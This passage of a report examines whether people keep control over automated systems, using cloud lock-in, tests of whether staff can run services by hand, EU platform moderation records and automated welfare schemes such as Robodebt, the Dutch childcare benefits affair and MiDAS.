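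The same paper describes a challenge in which over 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. The challenge had no control group, and Bursztyn runs a company that supplied data for the paper. But if the figure is roughly right, the students who cut back together moved most of that time to other platforms and gained little control over their use of social media as a whole.

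Companies can also deliberately make their products harder to leave. iPhones show messages from other phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating features that increase demand for a product by making life worse for people who don't use it.

### Why so few organisations change cloud provider

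An organisation that leaves a system, such as a cloud computing service, may have to rebuild everything it built on that system. Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so a bank or hospital does not need its own machines. The two largest providers in the UK are Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Services also differ between providers, so customers who switch have to adapt their software, and their staff may not know the new provider's tools.

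Like a low override rate, a low switching rate is ambiguous, because satisfied customers also stay. Customers told the CMA that they valued the quality of these services. But AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Competition would normally reduce such returns if customers could switch easily.

Governments have mostly started with the fees. The EU's Data Act limits what providers may charge departing customers to costs directly linked to the switch, according to *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, from the British investigation. As adopted in 2023, the Act bans these charges from 12 January 2027. It does not apply in Britain, but AWS and Microsoft have agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

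Suppose a hospital group pays £1 million a year for cloud services, and a rival offers the same services for 10% less. Moving would cost £20,000 in egress fees, £600,000 to rewrite software, £150,000 to retrain staff and £400,000 to run both systems during the change. The savings would take 11.7 years to cover these costs, or 11.5 years without the egress fees. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that ending egress fees does little for competition. The fees matter more to an organisation that stores a lot of data and spends little on other cloud services, and the CMA considers them a key barrier for such customers.

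AI may reduce the larger costs of switching. The CMA expects AI coding agents to cut some of the engineering work involved, so AI could make it easier for organisations to leave a provider even as it makes them more dependent in other ways. In October 2026, the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft had both cut fees but must do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*).

Social media users would find it easier to leave together than alone, but cloud customers would probably find it harder. AWS has 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google, the third-largest provider, has 5–10%. A single AWS customer could move to Google next month, but if all of them tried to, Google would need to grow to four to nine times its present size, and new data centres take years to build. A regulator who asked each customer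 about its own exit cost would therefore underestimate what it would cost the country to stop relying on AWS.

An outage forces many customers off a system at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority. Few of the people affected had chosen AWS, and many had probably never heard of it.

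According to Amazon, two copies of an automatic program that maintained a database service's internet address interfered with each other and left the address blank. The software could not repair this, so engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then the fault had also disrupted the system for starting new servers, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. That system fully recovered about 14 hours after the outage began.

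The fourteen-hour outage is evidence that organisations which seem independent can all depend on the same component, and that customers with no working copy of their service elsewhere can only wait. It is only weak evidence that the cloud is unreliable, because fourteen hours is 0.16% of a year and many organisations' own servers are probably down for longer than that.

### Could people still run it by hand?

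Some systems have no rival to switch to, so the only alternative is for people to do the work again. Reversal capacity is the skills, staff, records and legal powers needed to return an automated function to people. A rough way to measure it is to ask whether staff could run the service by hand, for how long, and when anyone last checked.

In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. They could do this because the distributors still had manual controls and employees who knew how to use them, both of which a more modern network might lack.

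Skill is the hardest part of reversal capacity to judge from records, since a qualification that someone has not used for ten years looks the same as one they used yesterday. Some measurements come from medicine, including a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four centres in Poland that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from before and after the AI was introduced.

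Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The doctors were experienced, and the drop of about a fifth appeared within roughly three months. However, the total number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The sample is also small, so the true drop could be anywhere from under 2 percentage points to over 10.

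Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last much better than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. The group was small, and nobody had tested the pilots before they came to rely on automation. But the results matter for designing drills, because staff might pass a test of which switches to press and still be unable to run the service when something unexpected happens.

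### A test for an infrastructure operator

An operator can measure its reversal capacity by switching off the automation for a while under controlled conditions. Consider a water company whose software decides when to run its pumps. It could carry out the following test every three months:

1. Set a minimum standard in advance, such as safe water pressure in every district.
2. Choose the staff at random from everyone who is supposed to be able to do the job, so that one well-practised team doesn't take every test.
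3. Disconnect the software from the pumps for an eight-hour shift, but leave it running in the background so that it can take over if pressure falls too low.
4. Introduce a surprise, such as a faulty sensor reading.
5. Record how long people took to assume control, how much of the normal service they delivered, and which tasks they could not do without the supplier's help.

Passing the test would show that people can run the pumps for a day, but not that they can do it for a month. Suppose the work takes six people per shift, with three shifts a day. That is 126 individual shifts a week, so if each person works five, the company needs 26 qualified people. If it has only 12, they could cover the work by each working 12 hours every day, which might be possible for a week. The company should therefore publish the test result together with how long its current staff could keep going.

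Four tests a year would cost about £28,000, assuming two observers, labour at £30 an hour and £5,000 of wasted energy per test. Maintaining the capacity being tested can cost far more. Employing another 14 people full time at £50,000 each would cost £700,000 a year. Giving two weeks' practice a year to 14 employees who have other jobs would cost about £34,000, but they would be less skilled.

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a ten-day software failure, which would cost £5 million a day if nobody could run the pumps by hand. The expected loss is £500,000 a year. If the part-time reserve could prevent even a quarter of that, society would save more than the £62,000 that the tests and the reserve cost together. But if customers bear nine-tenths of the loss, the company's own share is only £50,000, and it would save money by giving up the ability to run the pumps by hand. Like the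 Ithaca travellers, it would be acting sensibly for itself but removing an option other people valued. A regulator would probably have to require the tests.

Some functions are too dangerous to test live, which is why pilots use simulators. Others can't go back to people, such as processing a country's card payments, which no number of clerks could do by hand. For the second kind, the equivalent test is whether another supplier could take over using the operator's own records and software.

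### Is dependence on a reliable system a loss of control?

Most people could not purify their own water, but few feel they have lost control as a result. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a system that reliably delivers what people want increases their control. Keeping staff in practice at every task a machine does better would also take time from work that people value more. By this argument, a system may be hard to leave simply because it is very useful.

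Useful systems are harder to leave, so difficulty leaving is by itself poor evidence of lost control. But reliability is evidence only that a system does what its operators set it up to do, and collective control also includes the ability to change those goals. Households can't leave the mains water supply, but they keep some collective control over its terms because a regulator can limit its price and order repairs, and a government can replace the company that runs it.

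Suppose only an outside supplier understands the software that runs a city's water pumps. After ten years without a fault, the supplier doubles its fee and refuses to change how the software rations water in a drought. If the city would need 18 months to install a replacement and could run the pumps by hand for only a week, it has little choice but to accept these terms. A city that could run its pumps by hand for 18 months could refuse, and the supplier might never make the demand. Both cities would have the same reliability record, so an auditor should compare how long people could run a service themselves with how long it would take to replace the system.

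## What do the records of online platforms show?

Large online platforms are the best-documented case of people gaining options under rules they do not set. Users can adjust what they see in more ways than they could ten years ago, but the companies still decide what each setting does, which posts to remove and whose accounts to close. Users also lose out if they leave while others stay, as the surveys of TikTok and Instagram users found. Since 2023, EU law has required platforms to publish records of their decisions, so it is possible to try the indicators on real data.

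### What users can adjust

YouTube has buttons for rejecting a video or a whole channel. TikTok has sliders for seeing more or less of a topic, and Bluesky lets people choose among feeds that other users have built. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle content, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, which means using data about a person's past activity.

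A setting may give users little influence over their feed. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommendations. The button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback for some volunteers and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

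YouTube replied that it does not intend these controls to block whole topics, and it may have changed them in the four years since. But the test is still a good model for measuring individual choice, because it measured the effect of each option instead of counting the options.

Switching off personalisation has a larger effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. People may have good reasons not to use a chronological feed, but it also matters how easily they can keep it on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the personalised feed when they reopened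 the app, and ordered Meta, which owns both, to keep the feed people had chosen.

The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people use the feed without profiling. Even if everyone used that feed, each person would have changed only their own, and the company would still decide what else to offer and what the default is.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once let users vote on its rules, under a system it introduced in 2009 after a backlash over its terms of use. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a study of the system, a proposed change went to a vote only if it attracted 7,000 user comments, and the result bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. Over about three years, two of eleven proposals reached a vote. The founding documents had also gone to a vote, without needing the comments first.

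ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* covers the first Facebook vote, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* covers the second. The figures for the third come from *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Elliot Schrage, then a Facebook vice president.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 60 million | Adopted the new terms, as voters wanted |
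| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 253 million | Made the changes despite the vote |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | Made the changes despite the vote |

Facebook's December 2012 proposal included ending user votes on its policies. 88% of voters wanted to keep the existing rules, but the result would have been binding only if about 450 times as many people had voted. The new policies took effect at once, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. They also let Facebook combine its data with Instagram's.

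Schrage wrote that Facebook had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, and that less than 1% had taken part. Most people may not have cared, or they may have seen no point in voting when the quorum was out of reach. The quorum was a share of a growing user base, so the number of votes needed grew fivefold between the first vote and the last, while the number cast hardly changed. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the first vote "democracy theatre". It also reports that a Facebook lawyer said in 2009 that the company would lower the threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012.

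The votes also show that calculating control from written rules can be misleading. If we assume, in the spirit of Coleman's measures, that each user is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or stay away, expected turnout is two-thirds. That is well above the 30% threshold, so the rules appear to give users real power over the company, but actual turnout in the last vote was under 0.1%.

### Meta's Oversight Board

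Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, gives people a different way to challenge the company's rules. The panel, which includes academics, journalists and civil society figures, issues binding rulings on selected cases and non-binding recommendations about the rules, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

In 2022 the Board received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 case decisions, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It chooses cases that raise wider questions about a rule, much as a supreme court does, rather than trying to settle every complaint. Its recommendations are therefore a better guide to its influence than the share of appeals it decides.

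According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this figure does not show how many rules changed. Turner gives one example of a change, in which Meta followed the Board's guidance and made its notices more specific when it removes content that a government has reported as illegal. The Board is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

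The Board has made Meta's rules easier to challenge. But users do not elect its members, and Meta can reject any of its recommendations, so it gives users much less formal power than a binding vote would have. In practice it may have achieved more than the votes did, because none of them came close to binding the company.

### What the EU makes platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires two kinds of record. When a platform removes or restricts something, it must send the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also file an anonymised copy in a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. Companies must also publish summary reports, at least every six months for platforms with 45 million or more users in the EU. These reports have had to follow a common template since July 2025, and platforms published the first ones using it in February 2026,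 according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated. The 180-day total had grown by 12% from a month earlier, when the Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page listed 3.4 billion.

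Most of the statements come from Google Shopping, a service that lists products from online shops, so these figures are not mainly about social media. According to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping files hundreds of millions a month, nearly all of them about product listings it has taken down as out of scope. AliExpress, an online marketplace, is another large contributor.

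The overall automation rate can therefore change even if no platform changes how it works. Suppose one shopping service files 3 billion statements, 35% of them fully automated, and all other platforms file 0.8 billion, 73% of them fully automated. The overall rate is 43%. If the shopping service then doubles its volume, the rate falls to about 39%, and people would appear to take part in a larger share of decisions. Tracking human involvement on one platform and for one kind of decision at a time avoids this problem.

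Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements about moderation decisions that eight social media platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. The platforms applied 99.13% of these decisions uniformly across the EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any real variation between countries.

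A decision about one post usually takes effect in about 30 countries, and no country's public has its own version of the rules. Much of this is harmless, since some content, such as a fake investment scheme, is unwelcome everywhere. It matters more where context differs, as with political insults or jokes about religion. Researchers can't tell from the database how often context differs, because platforms don't have to record the language of the content. Papaevangelou and Votta also found that decisions tended to be slower when a person was involved. For TikTok decisions that applied only in France, the median delay was over 30 days. Pressing platforms to act faster may therefore reduce the share of decisions that a person considers.

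### Two sets of records that disagree

The common template let researchers check the summary reports against the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. One comparison covered the number of decisions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms and conditions, which should be the same in the reports and the database.

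| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
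| X | None | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues suggest that platforms prepare their database records and summary reports through partly separate processes and interpret the same obligations differently. X had the worst database records of the eight platforms but one of the best summary reports. This looks more like poor coordination than an attempt to hide something, but that explanation doesn't help an outsider find out how many posts YouTube restricted.

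The labels for automation are even less reliable. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation in their summaries, but they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but it claims very high levels of full automation in its summary report.

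TikTok marked 91% of its 169 million statements as fully automated, and those make up 24% of all statements from the eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram filed another 38%, and Pinterest 27%. If all of those were really fully automated too, the fully automated share would be at least 89%. The true share is probably somewhere between 24% and 89%, a range too wide to show any plausible change from one year to the next. The 43% figure for the whole database has the same weakness because it relies on the platforms' own labels.

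TikTok is the clearest case of a large platform that openly relies on machines to remove content. According to Social Media Today, it removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated systems are. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, rounded to two decimal places, but only 52% recall, meaning that its systems caught about half of the content they should have. Accuracy can be high despite low recall when few posts break the rules. If one post in 100,000 does, a system that misses half of these posts and makes no other errors still classifies 99.9995% of all posts correctly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a platform enforces its rules well.

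In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than laws against illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Companies' terms are clearly the main rules on what people may post, but the 99% figure exaggerates how little the law overlaps with them. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they record only the breach of their terms. Snapchat, the only platform that systematically recorded the overlap, marked 28.9% of its terms-based decisions as also involving illegal content.

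### How often users win appeals

The DSA gives users a free appeal to the platform itself. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the results from the largest platforms' harmonised reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million appeals and reversed 17.7 million of their decisions in full or in part, or 39.1%. Rates differed enormously between services:

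| Service | Appeals decided | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Like those for Medicare Advantage, these reversal rates are ambiguous. Google Shopping's 90% could mean that it wrongly removes many listings, but some sellers may have corrected their listings before appealing, in which case the first decision was right. YouTube's 10% could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of all such suspensions. This could mean that it receives unusually many unfounded appeals or that it is unusually quick to label appeals unfounded.

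Maynard's reversal rate of 39% excludes the 17.8 million complaints that Google Search received, because Google Search reported no outcomes for them. The rate would be 28% if Google Search had rejected them all and 56% if it had accepted them all. The Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, a longer period than Maynard's. The 30% and 39% figures cover different sets of services, so the rise does not show that appeals have become fairer.

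The share of decisions that people appeal is harder to work out because the two totals conflict. TikTok's 15.4 million appeals amount to 6% of the decisions in its summary report but 9% of those in the database. Some appeals come from people who reported a post that TikTok left up, so the share of removals that people appeal is lower. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, which is 3% of the summary report's total or 4% of the database's. Appeals therefore leave the great majority of decisions in place, and nobody has checked a random sample of the decisions that people did not appeal.

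The appeals process may also discourage people or weaken their cases. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. German consumer groups examined ten platforms and found technical barriers and manipulative design in their complaint systems, according to MLex's *Major platforms’ DSA reporting failures flagged by German consumer groups* (2026).

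### What happens when an outsider reviews the case

Users who lose an appeal, or don't file one, can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

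That percentage is probably misleading, and the records of one of the bodies show why. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received over 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. About 12,400 were eligible, and it made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
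| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Received no content and found for the user by default | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. When the platform did not send the content, the Centre decided for the user by default. Including these default decisions, users won 88% of the time, close to Maynard's figure for all such bodies, but nobody independent considered whether the user was right in the default cases.

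The 59% is not an error rate for the platforms either. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Campaign groups supplied many of these cases and had good reason to pick posts that clearly broke the rules. Three of the groups account for more than 1,000 reviewed cases. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of the hate speech cases. Without the hate speech cases, the overall figure drops to 48%.

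Platforms also influence which cases the Centre can review. When a platform has removed content, the Centre depends on it to supply a copy, and in about two-thirds of these disputes the platform did not. If platforms tended to withhold content in cases they would have lost, the true rate of disagreement is higher than the published one. But they may also have had innocent reasons. YouTube said it could not share users' data without a privacy agreement, according to Courthouse News, and it has since signed one and begun sending content.

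People whose accounts had been closed were the least likely to get an independent review. They brought over 5,000 eligible disputes, 44% of the total, but the Centre was able to review the content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Independent review matters most for these decisions because losing an account can cut people off from friends, photographs and income.

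Even a full win may change nothing, because the Centre's decisions are not binding. The Centre made more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, a non-profit organisation reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram. The Centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed up.

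The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, taking account of human rights, and does not comment on the policies in general. A user who thinks a rule is wrong has nothing to appeal if the platform applied it correctly. The campaign groups partly get around this by filing many disputes on one subject and using the results as evidence of a wider failure. Digiq, a Slovak group, won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. The Centre passed examples from all three groups to the Commission, which can investigate and fine platforms. If this led to a change, it would count as a successful rule-level challenge, but so far the groups have shown only that the problem exists.

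### Falling control, or control users never had?

These records mostly reveal a long-standing lack of control. They do not show a decline, and they can't show how much control users had earlier, because the database starts in September 2023 and the comparable summary reports start in July 2025. There is also little reason to think users once had more say over how platforms moderate content. Companies wrote the rules from the start, and before the DSA many people never learned why a post had disappeared.

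The clearest exception is Facebook. In 2012 its users lost a formal right to decide the rules together by vote, while their individual options were growing. The loss was real but smaller than it first appears, because the votes had never bound the company. The company could remove the right because almost nobody used it, though the procedure might have become powerful with a lower quorum.

The public's control over platforms has probably grown in the EU. An elected parliament and national governments passed a law that forced some of the world's largest companies to explain their decisions, hear appeals and offer a feed not based on profiling. Few users could have obtained any of these on their own. The platforms' poor compliance limits this gain but does not cancel it. Researchers could find the conflicting figures only because the law required both sets.

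A stronger argument that collective control is falling rests on how much of life now takes place on platforms. If people move their news, trade and political arguments from institutions whose rules they can change to services whose rules they can't, they lose collective control, even if each move is sensible and each service treats its users a little better every year. The DSA records can't show this loss because they cover only what happens inside each service. Measuring it would require data on how much people rely on each service and who can change its rules.

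A large platform can still give its users collective control by leaving many of its rules to them. Wikipedia is big enough to fall under the strictest requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act, and volunteers write and revise most of its policies. Its users have far fewer personal settings than TikTok's, but those who take part have much more say over the rules.

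## What does automated government decision-making show?

Governments differ from platforms because the public already has formal ways to control them, through parliaments, courts and elections. But when an agency automates its decisions, it applies the law as its programmers wrote it, which may differ from the law parliament passed.

### From the counter to the code

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how large Dutch agencies had moved decisions from officials who judged cases to designers who wrote software. In the student grants office, officials once knew most applicants and had wide discretion within the rules. If the head of the office saw a student arrive by car, he might decide that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

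Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step needed standard inputs from the step before it, so the rules became more detailed. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff mainly typed in forms, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. By about 2000, students were entering the data themselves.

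Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and computers then took over most cases, and the law stopped allowing that reduction.

System designers still exercised discretion, because they had to turn vague legal terms into exact conditions. For example, the designers of the student grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A designer's bad judgement affects everyone who meets the same condition, rather than only the applicant whose case a clerk is deciding.

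Automation could still increase the public's control, since software applies parliament's rules more consistently than individual officials do. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported the officials making them. Most errors in that research occurred when the software covered only part of a problem and officials relied on it too heavily.

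They were more worried about who checks the designers. They proposed that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees online, and that hardship clauses let officials depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust. They also noted that the Netherlands had never openly debated whether it wanted this change. Ministers and officials had approved it one regulation and one computer system at a time, much as travellers' separate decisions about individual trips led to the closure of the Ithaca railway.

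Their account covers agencies that process very large numbers of similar cases, and evidence on how far other agencies have followed is limited. Three well-documented failures show what can go wrong in high-volume agencies.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it thought it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked:

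1. Software took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.
3. If the two differed, the person had to explain why.
4. If they did not explain it well enough, the government declared a debt. It could then take the money from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

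Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, they appear to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though they owe nothing.

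Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission report quoted in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reports. The government managed this by making recipients do the checking, which often meant finding payslips from years earlier. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) adds that the debt letters left out the compliance helpline's number and that the online portal was hard to use.

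The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. All of these claims were invalid because averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. Some of the people may still have been overpaid by a different amount, so there is no simple error rate.

People could appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging. The government accepted or ignored these rulings case by case and kept using the method. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help others who appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the decisions that settle important points of law or policy.

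Lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy first warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the law. In February 2015, ministers read that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but averaging continued for almost three more years, ending five years after the first legal advice.

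Compensation took even longer. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a A$112 million settlement and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved this second settlement in June 2026, and the last payments are due in 2028.

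Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so much of it is money the government was never entitled to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the authority pursued suspected fraud from 2013:

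1. A self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, selected suspicious ones. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
2. An official checked the selected application and could ask for more documents.
3. If the official found a mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority could set the whole year's allowance to zero and demand all of it back.
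4. If officials also decided that the parent had been malicious or grossly negligent, they refused a repayment plan based on what the parent could afford. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and could lose their car or home.

A parent who received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of their own contribution could therefore owe the full €10,000. The authority also stopped payments to all the clients of some childcare agencies before investigating individual parents. Its managers assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but had no data to support this.

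Officials took part in most of these decisions, so removing people was not the main problem. Their review achieved little because they applied an all-or-nothing rule and expected parents to be dishonest. The law did not clearly require that rule. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the mistake, though a case could be made for the strict approach. Ministers had decided against a hardship clause when they drafted the law because they wanted the benefits office to run like a machine.

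Parents could object, but the authority was slow and did not keep the review independent of the official who had made the decision. They could then go to court, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. Officials at the social affairs ministry had first called full repayment a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules more than six years earlier, in August 2013. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on a group of 232 families in August 2017, but ministers treated it as an isolated case.

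The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The exact number is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the government paid at least 20,000 people who were not really victims, which would total at least €600 million at €30,000 or more each. Nobody has a reliable error rate for the original decisions, and one can't be calculated from the number of people compensated.

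### MiDAS

The US state of Michigan launched its unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, in October 2013. A consultant had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", because they saw the penalty as too harsh. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how the system found people guilty:

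1. MiDAS compared claims with wages that employers had reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks, as Robodebt did with fortnights.
2. If someone appeared to have worked while claiming, it sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. It could go back six years.
3. If they did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they ticked certain answers, including "I needed the money", even if they denied lying.
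4. It demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, then took the money from tax refunds and wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who led a lawsuit over the system, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal to an administrative judge, but many learned about the decision only after the deadline.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state found that 93% of those it first reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The computer had decided most of the reviewed cases alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) then reported that it had reversed 47.5% of 14,454 other cases, most of which had involved staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had relied on averaged wages. Human involvement may have prevented some mistakes, although the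 two groups may also have differed in other ways.

The agency later estimated that MiDAS had potentially decided only about 14.8% of fraud cases by itself. But in the others, staff could reach a decision by following the same decision trees as the software, and a person who must treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud has no more discretion than a computer.

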